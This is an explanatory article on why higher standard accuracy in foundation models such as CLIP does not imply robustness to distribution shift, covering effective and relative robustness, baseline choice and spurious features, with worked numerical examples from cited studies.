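# Why higher accuracy from foundation models does not imply robustness to distribution shift

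## What does it mean to say that accuracy does not imply robustness?

A foundation model is a neural network that developers train once, on broad data and at large scale, so that it can be adapted to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a Stanford University report, introduced the term. Its examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3, and CLIP, which links images to text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) also applies the term to systems that generate pictures and video.

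Developers usually judge an adapted model by its standard accuracy, which is its accuracy on test data from the same source as the task data they trained it on. In use, the data often come from, for example, another hospital, another country or a later year. This difference is called a distribution shift, and a model is robust to the shift to the degree that it keeps performing well.

Standard accuracy alone may give little idea of how well a model will perform under distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to recognise tumour tissue in slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% standard accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is what guessing gives, to 95%. These models predate current foundation models, but pre-training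 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did not make accuracy at the new hospital any easier to predict.

### The encoder, the head and three ways of using them

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from image classification, where an adapted model has two parts. The encoder, written φ, turns an image x into a vector φ(x), the representation. The head, written W, is in the simplest case a matrix with one row for each class. Multiplying the two gives a score for each class,

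scores(x) = W φ(x),

and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The common ways of using a foundation model differ in which of the two parts the task's labelled data can change.

In zero-shot use they change neither. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step adjusted both encoders on a batch of N image-text pairs, to make the vectors of the N true pairs more similar and those of the N² − N false pairings less similar. To build a classifier, a user only has to write down the names of the classes. The text encoder turns each name into a vector, and those vectors become the rows of W. This zero-shot classifier matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50,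 a widely used image network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

A linear probe uses labelled task data only to fit W, while φ stays frozen. Full fine-tuning also continues training the encoder, so every weight in φ and W can change. Earlier work had found fine-tuning more accurate than linear probing on most image datasets. Radford and colleagues nonetheless preferred linear probes for judging CLIP, because fine-tuning adapts the representation to each dataset and can mask failures of pre-training. A good score after fine-tuning depends on both the new φ and the new W, so it may reveal little about the pre-trained φ.

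### Shifts, and the test sets that contain them

Suppose that someone wants to estimate poverty from satellite pictures, an example that Bommasani and colleagues use. The encoder learns from unlabelled images of the whole world. The developer adapts it with labelled examples from Nigeria and then applies it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. Write P for the distribution of Nigerian examples and Q for the Malawian ones. For a model f,

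standard accuracy = the probability that f(x) = y when (x, y) comes from P,

accuracy under shift = the probability that f(x) = y when (x, y) comes from Q.

The pre-training data appear in neither line. Malawi counts as a shift because the labelled task data exclude it, even if the encoder has already processed thousands of pictures of Malawi. For foundation models, "out of distribution" therefore means outside the task's training data, and such inputs may still be common in the pre-training set.

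*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified. The new hospital is an example because its laboratory stains and scans tissue differently, and nobody edited the slides to make them hard. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing images, for instance by adding simulated fog to each photograph in a test set.

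An adversarial shift is a small change chosen to make the model err. In one of the attacks that Taori and colleagues ran, no pixel value could move by more than 2/255 of its range, and an optimisation procedure searched within that limit for the change that most raised the model's loss. They classify these attacks as synthetic shifts because, like other synthetic shifts, the attacks modify existing images. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, list adversarial attacks separately from noise and distortion. That separation is more useful here because an attacker computes a new change for each model and image, while simulated fog doesn't depend on the model.

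A handful of test sets recur throughout this literature.

- ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes. Its own test set supplies the standard accuracy in most studies of vision models.
- ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered by following the original ImageNet procedure closely.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures.
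- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A contains unedited web photographs, in 200 classes, that a ResNet-50 classified wrongly.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.
- WILDS is a collection of datasets from practical applications. It includes Camelyon17 (the tissue slides described above), FMoW (satellite images, with later years as the shift) and iWildCam (animal photographs from camera traps in new places).

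The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", but the images are real, unperturbed photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded them and kept the ones that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified, so the set is a natural shift with adversarially selected images. Because of this selection, models weaker than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rises steeply among stronger models.

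A model may score lower on a second test set simply because that set is harder or has worse labels. Taori and colleagues guard against this by using natural test sets with human-reviewed labels and by computing standard accuracy on the same classes as the shifted set. They also cite an experiment in which humans scored about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Label quality is less certain for ObjectNet. Borji pointed out possible problems with its labels, though he still found a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for them.

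### Three claims in one sentence

"More accurate models are more robust" can mean at least three things:

1. As standard accuracy rises, accuracy under shift rises too.
2. The shift costs the more accurate model less than its standard accuracy would lead one to predict.
3. The more accurate model withstands inputs that someone has built to fool it.

There is a lot of evidence that accuracy under shift rises with standard accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods to modern vision networks, and plotted each one's accuracy under shift against its standard accuracy. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost on a straight line after they rescaled the axes. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 98.4% among 162 models for the satellite images of FMoW. Changing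 the size of the training set or the length of training moved a model along the line but not off it. For someone who expects a shift like these and can pick only one model, the one with the highest standard accuracy is usually the best choice.

The tissue slides and some kinds of added noise are exceptions to this pattern. Another comes from the foundation model CLIP. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to it using ImageNet's training data, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, while average accuracy over seven natural shifts fell slightly.

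If every model lay exactly on the line, accuracy under shift would always rise with standard accuracy, but no model would be more robust in the sense of doing better under shift than its standard accuracy predicts. People confuse these two kinds of improvement in practice. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and concluded that many apparent gains in robustness came from higher accuracy on the standard test. They therefore measure what they call effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the trend predicts.

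Resistance to attack is further away still, because it replaces an average with a worst case. If ε is the largest change the attacker may make, the relevant quantity is

adversarial accuracy = the probability that f(x + δ) = y for every change δ no larger than ε.

Suppose a model classifies a photograph correctly under 999 of 1,000 random disturbances. In a test with random noise, that photograph barely lowers the model's accuracy. In an adversarial test, it counts as an error if the attacker can find the remaining disturbance. Measurements of standard accuracy and of accuracy under natural shifts don't include a search for such isolated failures, so they can't rule them out. Bommasani and colleagues reported that the foundation models of 2021 showed little gain in robustness to worst-case perturbations, although CLIP held up surprisingly well under shifts that no adversary had designed.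 They thought robustness to such shifts might still help against real attackers, who often have limited access to the model, but they left the question open.

Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A hospital choosing between two finished classifiers cares about accuracy on its own patients, whether or not a trend line predicted that accuracy. A researcher who says that a new training method makes models robust needs to show more, that the method does something any other gain in accuracy would not have done. Neither kind of evidence is enough for a filter that people have reason to evade.

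### A promising route with known gaps

Bommasani and colleagues gave a mixed assessment of whether pre-training brings robustness. They called foundation models a particularly promising approach. Many earlier remedies worked only for narrow types of shift, whereas pre-training on large and varied data had improved accuracy under several, including image corruptions, new regions in satellite imagery, and new topics in text. Their main evidence compared CLIP with a conventionally trained ResNet. Both scored 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 6 points higher on ImageNetV2 and 35 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch. Because the two models had equal standard accuracy, these differences mean that CLIP lost less accuracy under shift. They also show that the size of CLIP's advantage depends heavily on which shift is tested.

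Bommasani and colleagues also described shifts that pre-training may not help with. Some involve spurious features, which predict the label in the training distribution but not reliably elsewhere. For example, grass predicts cows in many photo collections, and a surgeon's skin markings can predict a diagnosis. They did not expect larger models to be a simple fix, because these features help on the training data and nothing in the training objective marks them as unreliable. Varied pre-training data can weaken a spurious association that exists only in part of the data, but it can also introduce associations that were absent from the task data, as researchers had already observed with demographic biases in language models.

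The other group of shifts consists of changes over time. The language models of 2021 could not keep up with changes in facts or language without retraining. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) extends this point to current systems, whose target distribution keeps changing after release, so that checking their robustness is more like monitoring a process than certifying a fixed classifier.

Later work also qualifies the Stanford report's optimism, showing that robustness depends on what happens to the encoder after pre-training. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (2024) compared models after fine-tuning on related tasks and found that those pre-trained on the richest and most diverse data were the least robust. These models had been the most robust before fine-tuning, but they lost more robustness than the others during it.

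### Whose robustness?

If φ and W can each gain or lose robustness, it is unclear what a robustness figure describes. In their NeurIPS tutorial *Foundational Robustness of Foundation Models*, Chen, Liu and Paul (2022) ask whether the pre-trained encoder is itself robust, and whether the models that people build on it for particular tasks are also robust. Their abstract contrasts the promise of general representations with considerable risks to robustness and privacy, which they attribute to the volume of data and the complexity of the networks.

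The encoder's robustness matters because thousands of task models may share one φ, and a defect in it can reach all of them. It also limits how much a change in the input can affect a linear head. Suppose that altering x to x′ moves the representation by a distance d = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, and let w₁ and w₂ be the rows of W for two classes. The lead of one class over the other can then change by at most ‖w₁ − w₂‖ · d. If d is small, a head with moderate weights can change its answer only where the decision was already close. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* proves related results, which tie the robustness of a linear head to that of the representation beneath it, whatever the method of pre-training. It therefore makes sense to look for ways to score φ before anyone has chosen a task.

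A steady encoder is not enough. The bound covers only small changes in the representation, and the change from a cow in a field to a cow on a beach is not small. If the head relies on grass, the prediction can fail even though φ represents both scenes faithfully. The bound also holds only for the φ in use, and full fine-tuning replaces that φ with a different one. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that encoders trained without labels generally resisted attacks better than a supervised counterpart, and that this advantage carried over to new tasks under a linear probe. Most of the difference disappeared after fine-tuning.

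## How is robustness measured separately from accuracy?

Taori and colleagues introduce the problem with two hypothetical models. One has a standard accuracy of 80% and scores 75% under a distribution shift. The other has a standard accuracy of 90% and scores 76% under the same shift. Ranking them by accuracy under shift puts the 90% model ahead by one point, even though its accuracy fell by 14 points and the other model's fell by only 5.

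The 76% reflects both the model's general ability at the task and how well it handles the change in the data. Its lead shrank from 10 points to one under the shift, so its general ability masks a poor response to the shift. Standard accuracy is therefore a confounder. To control for it, one has to compare each model's score under the shift with the score that ordinary models of the same standard accuracy reach.

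Comparing the drops (5 points against 14) doesn't show which model is more robust, because the usual size of the drop also depends on standard accuracy. A model at 95% usually loses less than a model at 60%, and a smaller loss is enough for people to notice that something is badly wrong.

### Effective and relative robustness

Write acc₁(f) for the standard accuracy of a model f and acc₂(f) for its accuracy under shift. Take a large number of models that nobody has tried to make robust, plot acc₂ against acc₁, and fit a curve β through the points. Then β(x) is the accuracy under shift that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. In this notation, effective robustness is

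ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Because accuracies stop at 0% and 100%, a straight line rarely fits them over the whole range. Researchers therefore stretch the axes near the ends. The probit scale replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point that has a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. (Φ is unrelated to the encoder φ.) On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has nearly the same effect.

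Suppose, purely for illustration, that ordinary models fall on a probit line with slope 1 and intercept −0.3:

Φ⁻¹(β(x)) = Φ⁻¹(x) − 0.3.

For a model with a standard accuracy of 75%, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.374, which converts back to an expected score of 64.6% under shift. If the model actually scores 70%, its ρ is about +5 points. For a model with a standard accuracy of 85%, the same steps give an expected score of 76.9%. If it scores 77%, its ρ is about zero. The 85% model is more accurate on both test sets, but it does no better under shift than expected from its standard accuracy.

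The table follows ordinary models along this line.

| Standard accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Drop in points | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48.1% | 11.9 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 64.6% | 10.4 | 0.86 |
| 85% | 76.9% | 8.1 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 83.7% | 6.3 | 0.93 |
| 95% | 91.1% | 3.9 | 0.96 |

Every row has ρ = 0, although the drop shrinks by two thirds from top to bottom. Judged by the drop, the 95% model would look far more robust than the 60% model. Of the two imaginary models from the start of the section, the one at 80% and 75% has a ρ of about +4 points against this baseline, and the one at 90% and 76% has a ρ of about −8 points.

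A positive ρ does not make a model worth using. Suppose a new training method turns the model at 85% and 77% into the one at 75% and 70%. Its ρ has risen from zero to about 5 points, but it now makes more mistakes on the shifted data as well as on the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, relative robustness. If f′ is the model that results from applying an intervention to f, then

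τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

Here τ is −7 points, so the method has done harm. This also happens with real models. On video frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average ρ of +4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5 points.

A positive τ isn't enough to show improved robustness either. A method that lifts a model from the 75% row of the table to the 85% row has a τ of more than 12 points and a ρ of zero. That is a large and useful improvement, but a bigger network or more labelled data of the same kind might have produced the same gain. An intervention has to raise accuracy under shift to be useful, and has to raise it beyond the baseline to support a claim of improved robustness.

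### The few interventions with positive results

Taori and colleagues applied these definitions in 2020 to the 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. They set the baseline with 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet with no attempt to improve robustness. Another 30 models were trained on much more data. Most of the rest used a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or a modified architecture.

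The standard models followed the baseline closely on ImageNetV2, where r² rounded to 1.00, and on ObjectNet, where it was 0.95. The fit was looser (0.83) on a set of YouTube video frames, whose categories match ImageNet's less well. Changes in architecture from AlexNet to EfficientNet had raised accuracy on both the original and the shifted test sets but had added little effective robustness.

Among the models more accurate than a ResNet-50, most of the clear exceptions on these natural shifts had seen extra data, and the gains were small:

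- a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had ρ = 2.1%;
- several ResNeXt models trained on a billion Instagram images had ρ = 1.5%;
- an EfficientNet-L2 trained with JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, had ρ = 1.1%.

The EfficientNet's accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the baseline implied a drop of 8.6 points. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23%, so the quantity of data can't be the whole explanation. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the other causes, because the EfficientNet also had a different architecture and learned partly from labels that another model assigned to the extra images.

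To examine the role of data more directly, the researchers trained models on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of ImageNet, and on 500, 250 and 125 of its classes. Larger training sets gave higher accuracy but left ρ unchanged on ImageNetV2. One explanation is that an extra sample from the same source teaches a model little about other sources. The experiment can't settle whether more data can raise ρ, because every subset was smaller than ImageNet and the researchers thought that size might begin to help only once standard accuracy had nearly stopped rising.

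How large ρ can get depends on the shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and cartoons, models trained with extra data reached a ρ of up to 29.1%, though again not uniformly. Without extra data, combining the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix gave a ρ of 11.2%. On the YouTube frames, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images met both requirements, with a ρ of 5.4% and a τ of 6.3%, but augmentations of this kind did not help consistently on the other natural shifts. A value of ρ therefore describes a model under one particular shift, and calling a model "effectively robust" is incomplete without naming that shift.

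### The best case for relying on accuracy

Standard accuracy can predict accuracy under shift so well that measuring robustness separately may seem unnecessary. Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models and found that the relationship between the two accuracies closely followed straight lines. On probit axes, R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.984 on FMoW. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of that set.

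On a plot of CIFAR-10.2 accuracy against CIFAR-10 accuracy, random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and deep networks fell on the same line, as did even models trained on only 1% of the training set. FMoW is perhaps the most persuasive case, because the shift comes from a practical application and the score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst.

In such a setting, a team that collects more labelled data can expect higher accuracy under shift, but ρ, the difference between acc₂ and β(acc₁), stays at zero. The model moves along the baseline line β, so both terms rise by the same amount.

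The line also lies below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. On the illustrative line above, a model needs a standard accuracy of 94.3% to reach 90% under shift, and the gap between the two accuracies disappears only as standard accuracy approaches 100%. A high R² means that this gap is predictable, but it can still be large.

Miller and colleagues also offered a simple theory of why such lines arise. Imagine two classes whose examples scatter around the points +μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier assigns an input to a class by the sign of its product with a weight vector θ. From the normal distribution it follows that

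Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now let the shift move the centre μ to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and change the spread to cσ. Substituting these into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (a/c) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (b/cσ) · θ·Δ/‖θ‖.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen independently of it. The last term is then of order 1/√d, which is nearly zero. The remaining terms give a straight line with slope a/c, which is the same for every classifier.

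The paper that proposes this toy model does not claim that it describes photographs. The toy model is useful because it shows how a trained model could deviate from the line. If θ contains information about Δ, the last term need not vanish. No amount of training data from the original source provides this information. Pre-training data from elsewhere may provide some, in which case a pre-trained model could lie above the line. Conversely, an attacker can choose Δ after inspecting θ, and the two accuracies may then have no simple relation.

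The theory also requires the shift to preserve the shape of the data's covariance. Miller and colleagues checked this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with noise of equal strength in every direction and 0.93 with noise whose covariance matched that of the images.

Pre-training improved robustness to some shifts but not others. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned had higher accuracy on both test sets, but for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW they stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photographs, they followed a different line. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that ImageNet teaches some tolerance to changes of viewpoint, which would help when a camera is in a new position but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

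### Are larger models more robust?

When comparing models of different sizes, it is easy to mistake a gain in accuracy for a gain in robustness. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 kinds of shift, including snow, fog, cartoons and pencil sketches, each at several strengths. Within DeiT-3, a family of vision transformers in five sizes, the larger models mostly lost less accuracy. Relative to the loss of AlexNet, an early network used as the reference, the average loss was 0.75 for the smallest model and 0.58 for the largest.

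The researchers then controlled for standard accuracy and found a partial correlation of −0.358 between model size and accuracy under shift. This means that, at the same standard accuracy, the larger models in this family tended to do slightly worse under shift. In their supplement, Dünkel and colleagues conclude that higher standard accuracy explains the improvement, not the additional parameters. In the main text, they more cautiously describe the improvement as "also due to" higher standard accuracy.

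The caution seems right, since the analysis covers a single family and the benchmark's figures don't fit the stronger conclusion well. On the generated images without any shift, all five models scored 91% or 92%, with no trend by size. At the strongest shift, accuracy rose steadily with model size, from 77% for the smallest to 81% for the largest. If standard accuracy means accuracy on the unshifted generated images, it can explain little of this increase. Accuracy on the real ImageNet test set might explain more. Whether standard accuracy explains the increase can therefore depend on which test set is used to measure that accuracy, and this problem becomes more serious when the models have different training data.

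### Which models and which test set define the baseline?

Taori and colleagues derived their baseline from models trained on ImageNet, for which ImageNet's own test set is the natural standard test. A zero-shot CLIP model was not trained on ImageNet, so that test set is already somewhat out of distribution for it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed that this mismatch can reverse the conclusion about whether a model is robust (*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, 2023).

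One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million image-text pairs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. When the researchers plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the CLIP models lay mostly above the ImageNet models and so appeared more robust. The researchers then built a second standard test set from held-out YFCC images. When they plotted the same ImageNetV2 scores against accuracy on that set, the ImageNet models lay mostly above the CLIP models.

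A model tends to score lower on a standard test that differs from its training data. A lower acc₁ lowers β(acc₁), which raises ρ. Each group of models therefore looked robust when the standard test came from the other group's data.

Shi and colleagues propose to control for both accuracies together. If x is a model's accuracy on the first standard test and y its accuracy on the second, the new baseline is a plane instead of a line:

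logit β(x, y) = w₁ logit x + w₂ logit y + b.

The weights w₁, w₂ and b were fitted to models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two. The clearest improvement came with CLIP models trained on LAION-15M, another collection of image-text pairs. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation among 107 models, and the two accuracies together explained 98%.

Adding a second predictor can never worsen the fit on the models used for fitting, so this improvement is partly automatic. A better check uses models that were not part of the fit, such as CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION. For these, the second predictor reduced the average error in predicting accuracy under shift from 22.6 points to 2.6.

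CLIP's effective robustness (ρ) nearly disappeared under the new baseline. Averaged over four shifts, ρ fell from 5.96 points to zero for the LAION models and from 2.59 to 0.77 for the YFCC models. The ImageNet models in the LAION comparison rose from −5.05 to about zero. They had started far below zero because the single-test baseline was fitted to all the groups together, whereas Taori and colleagues had fitted theirs only to standard ImageNet models. The choice of models for the baseline therefore affects ρ, as does the choice of test set.

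Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers once the baseline controls for accuracy on a LAION test set. The LAION models still recognised drawings far better than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but the new baseline changes the explanation for that advantage. If LAION includes many drawings, as a large collection of web images may well do, then accuracy on a LAION test set partly measures the ability to recognise drawings. Controlling for it therefore removes some of the benefit that a user hoped to get from pre-training. Shi and colleagues also point out that such test sets may be less foreign to models with large pre-training sets than to standard classifiers.

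Both baselines are valid for different purposes. Someone who needs a classifier for ImageNet's classes and expects sketches among the inputs can use ImageNet accuracy alone, because the source of the advantage doesn't matter to them. A researcher who claims that learning from image-text pairs adds robustness beyond the effect of the data needs the baseline with two tests.

The new baseline requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it cannot be used for models whose training data is private. It also assumes that the standard test sets resemble each other more closely than either resembles the shifted one. It does not explain why the outside LAION models still scored 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R.

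### Ratios, missing trends and saturated tests

Some researchers avoid baselines and divide accuracy under shift by standard accuracy. On the illustrative line, ordinary models with higher standard accuracy lose a smaller fraction of it under shift, so this ratio climbs from 0.80 to 0.96 although ρ is zero throughout. The two measures can therefore rank models in opposite orders. A model with 60% standard accuracy and 52% accuracy under shift has a ratio of 0.87 and a ρ of about +4 points, while a model at 90% and 83% has a higher ratio, 0.92, but a ρ slightly below zero.

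The choice of summary measure also affects which model appears to do better. In tests by Dünkel and colleagues, a CLIP model fell from 87% on unshifted images to 81% at the strongest shift, while ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, fell from 93% to 79%. ConvNeXt-B does better on their index of total error (0.36 against 0.42), but CLIP does better on their index of the increase in error (0.23 against 0.69), where lower is better for both. Neither index compares the models with a baseline for their standard accuracy, so neither can replace ρ. The researchers also used CLIP features to filter out unsuitable images, which may have favoured images that CLIP handles well and so overstated its advantage.

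Measuring effective robustness requires, among other things, a trend relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the shifted one. The tissue slides of Camelyon17 show no such trend, so there is no line from which to measure a residual. ImageNet-A has a trend, but it bends sharply at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select its images. Above the bend, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines on the two sides of the bend, and Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out.

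For ρ to be informative, the models must also differ enough in standard accuracy. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, found it uninformative for 11 encoders whose standard scores on blood cells all lay between 0.98 and 0.997. That range is too narrow to determine the slope of the line, so ρ merely ranks the models in the same order as their scores under shift.

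Sampling error makes this worse. With 1,000 test images, the standard error on the probit scale is about 0.04 units at 75% accuracy but about 0.12 at 99%. Suppose the baseline has slope 1 and predicts around 60% accuracy under shift for a model at 99%. An error of 0.12 units then moves that prediction, β, by almost 5 points, which is more than the effective robustness of the models with extra data that Taori and colleagues singled out in 2020.

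## Why can accuracy rise while robustness does not?

A spurious feature predicts the label equally well in training and in the standard test, so neither penalises a model for relying on it. Relying on it may be the only way to reach the highest accuracy on the standard test.

### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier recognises tumour tissue from two yes-or-no features. The core feature u, such as the shape of the cells, matches the correct label in 85% of cases at every hospital. The spurious feature v, such as the shade of the stain, matches it in 95% of training cases but only 60% of cases at a new hospital. These figures are illustrative. The label y and both features take the values +1 or −1. We assume that the two classes are equally common and that, within each class, the features' errors are independent.

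For the training distribution, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the label as

ln [P(y = +1 | u, v) / P(y = −1 | u, v)] = u · ln(0.85/0.15) + v · ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.73u + 2.94v.

The classifier with the highest possible standard accuracy predicts +1 when this sum is positive and −1 when it is negative. When u and v disagree, the sum has the same sign as v because 2.94 is larger than 1.73, so the classifier's prediction always equals v. It scores 95% on the standard test and 60% at the new hospital, while a classifier that uses only u scores 85% in both settings.

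At the new hospital, the right weight for v would be ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, so u would outweigh v instead. More slides from the original hospital can't show this, because 2.94 is the right weight there.

The classifier also becomes overconfident at the new hospital. When the features disagree, it assigns a probability of 77% to the label that v indicates. That label is correct in 77% of such cases on the standard test, but in only 21% at the new hospital.

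*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which a colour matched the label with probability p in training and 1 − p under the shift. A model restricted to a shape feature was about 85% accurate throughout. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, the training accuracy of an ordinary model with access to both features climbed towards 99%, while its accuracy under the shift fell to 14%. A model that used only colour would have scored 2% under the shift at p = 0.98, so the ordinary model apparently still used shape to some extent.

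Reliance on a spurious feature is thus a matter of degree. A crude way to represent this is a model that follows v on a randomly chosen fraction λ of its inputs and u on the rest. If u matches the label with probability q, then

standard accuracy = (1 − λ)q + 0.95λ,

accuracy under shift = (1 − λ)q + 0.60λ.

| Quality of the core feature (q) | Reliance on the spurious feature (λ) | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
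|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 85% | 0.5 | 90% | 72.5% |
| 85% | 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 92.5% | 75% |

Standard accuracy exceeds accuracy under shift by 0.35λ, whatever the value of q. A better core feature raises both accuracies by the same amount among models with the same λ (below 1). But if q is held at 85%, each point of standard accuracy gained by relying more on v lowers accuracy under shift by 2.5 points.

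Models that differ in architecture or amount of training data may differ mostly in q. That would explain why the two accuracies often rise together, even if all the models rely on v to some degree.

If training on the task data causes this reliance, models not trained on that data should lose less accuracy under shift. Miller and colleagues tested this by applying ImageNet models directly to CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all have counterparts in ImageNet. On a plot of CIFAR-10.2 accuracy against CIFAR-10 accuracy, these models followed a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10, and it was closer to equal accuracy on the two sets. They still did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10.2, so this reliance explains only part of the drop. The newer images may also be harder for current methods.

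### Equally accurate models that differ elsewhere

If the core feature u matches the label in 95% of cases, as often as the spurious feature v does in training, both weights are 2.94 and they cancel whenever the features disagree. In those cases, a model can follow u, follow v or choose between them at random, and all three options give 95% accuracy on the standard test. At the new hospital, the model scores 95% if it follows u, 60% if it follows v and 77.5% if it chooses at random.

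The training data and the objective do not determine which of several equally accurate models the training will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification. The outcome can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples.

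On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, models that were equally accurate on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the unseen hospital. The models still differed widely when Miller and colleagues averaged each one over ten training runs, so the random seed can't be the only cause. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably but did not eliminate it.

Some of the variation may come from the test set. Patches from one slide or hospital resemble each other, so a model that misclassifies one may misclassify many, and the test set contains less information than its number of images suggests. When Miller and colleagues simulated this by building CIFAR-10 test sets from altered copies of a few images, accuracy under shift varied much more between models.

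If the core feature's accuracy rises above 95%, the most accurate classifier will use that feature. At 96%, for instance, accuracy at the new hospital jumps from 60% to 96%. A better representation can therefore remove the problem entirely in this example, but improvements that leave the core feature below 95% don't make the most accurate classifier any better at the new hospital.

### Straight lines and reversed ones

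In the Gaussian model that Miller and colleagues propose, the two accuracies follow a straight line as long as the direction of the shift, Δ, is independent of the classifier's weights, θ. Their theorem also limits how far a linear classifier can stray from that line. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(acc₂) − (a/c) Φ⁻¹(acc₁)| ≤ (b/cσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d),

where d is the number of dimensions and a, b, c and σ have the same meaning as in the earlier equation for the line. With 100,000 dimensions, σ = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1, the bound for δ = 0.05 is about 0.004 units, too little to see on a plot.

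A spurious feature violates the assumption that Δ has a random direction, because training gives θ a large weight in the direction the shift moves the data. With a = c, b/(cσ) = 2 and 1,000 dimensions, a classifier with 95% standard accuracy typically has between 94% and 96% accuracy after the shift if Δ is random, but only 74% if the cosine between Δ and θ is −0.5. Models that differ in how strongly they use the spurious direction therefore no longer fall on the same line.

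*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes one way the trend can turn negative. The mechanism requires wrong labels in the training data and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a training image has the wrong label. Its core features point to the correct class, so a network that fits every training example can fit this one only by using nuisance features. After many such cases, the network has small weights on a large number of them. Their contributions largely cancel on the standard test, but add up under a shift that moves many of these features in an unfavourable direction.

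Their theorem covers linear classifiers. Let k be the number of nuisance features in use, each with a weight between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the shift pushes against these weights on average, let σ describe its randomness, and let m be the highest score the classifier gives to any input. If m is at most τγk, the shift turns a correctly classified positive example into an error with probability at least

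1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − m/k)² / (2σ²M²).

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and m = 2, this minimum rises from 22% with 50 nuisance features to 99% with 100, even though no single weight has grown.

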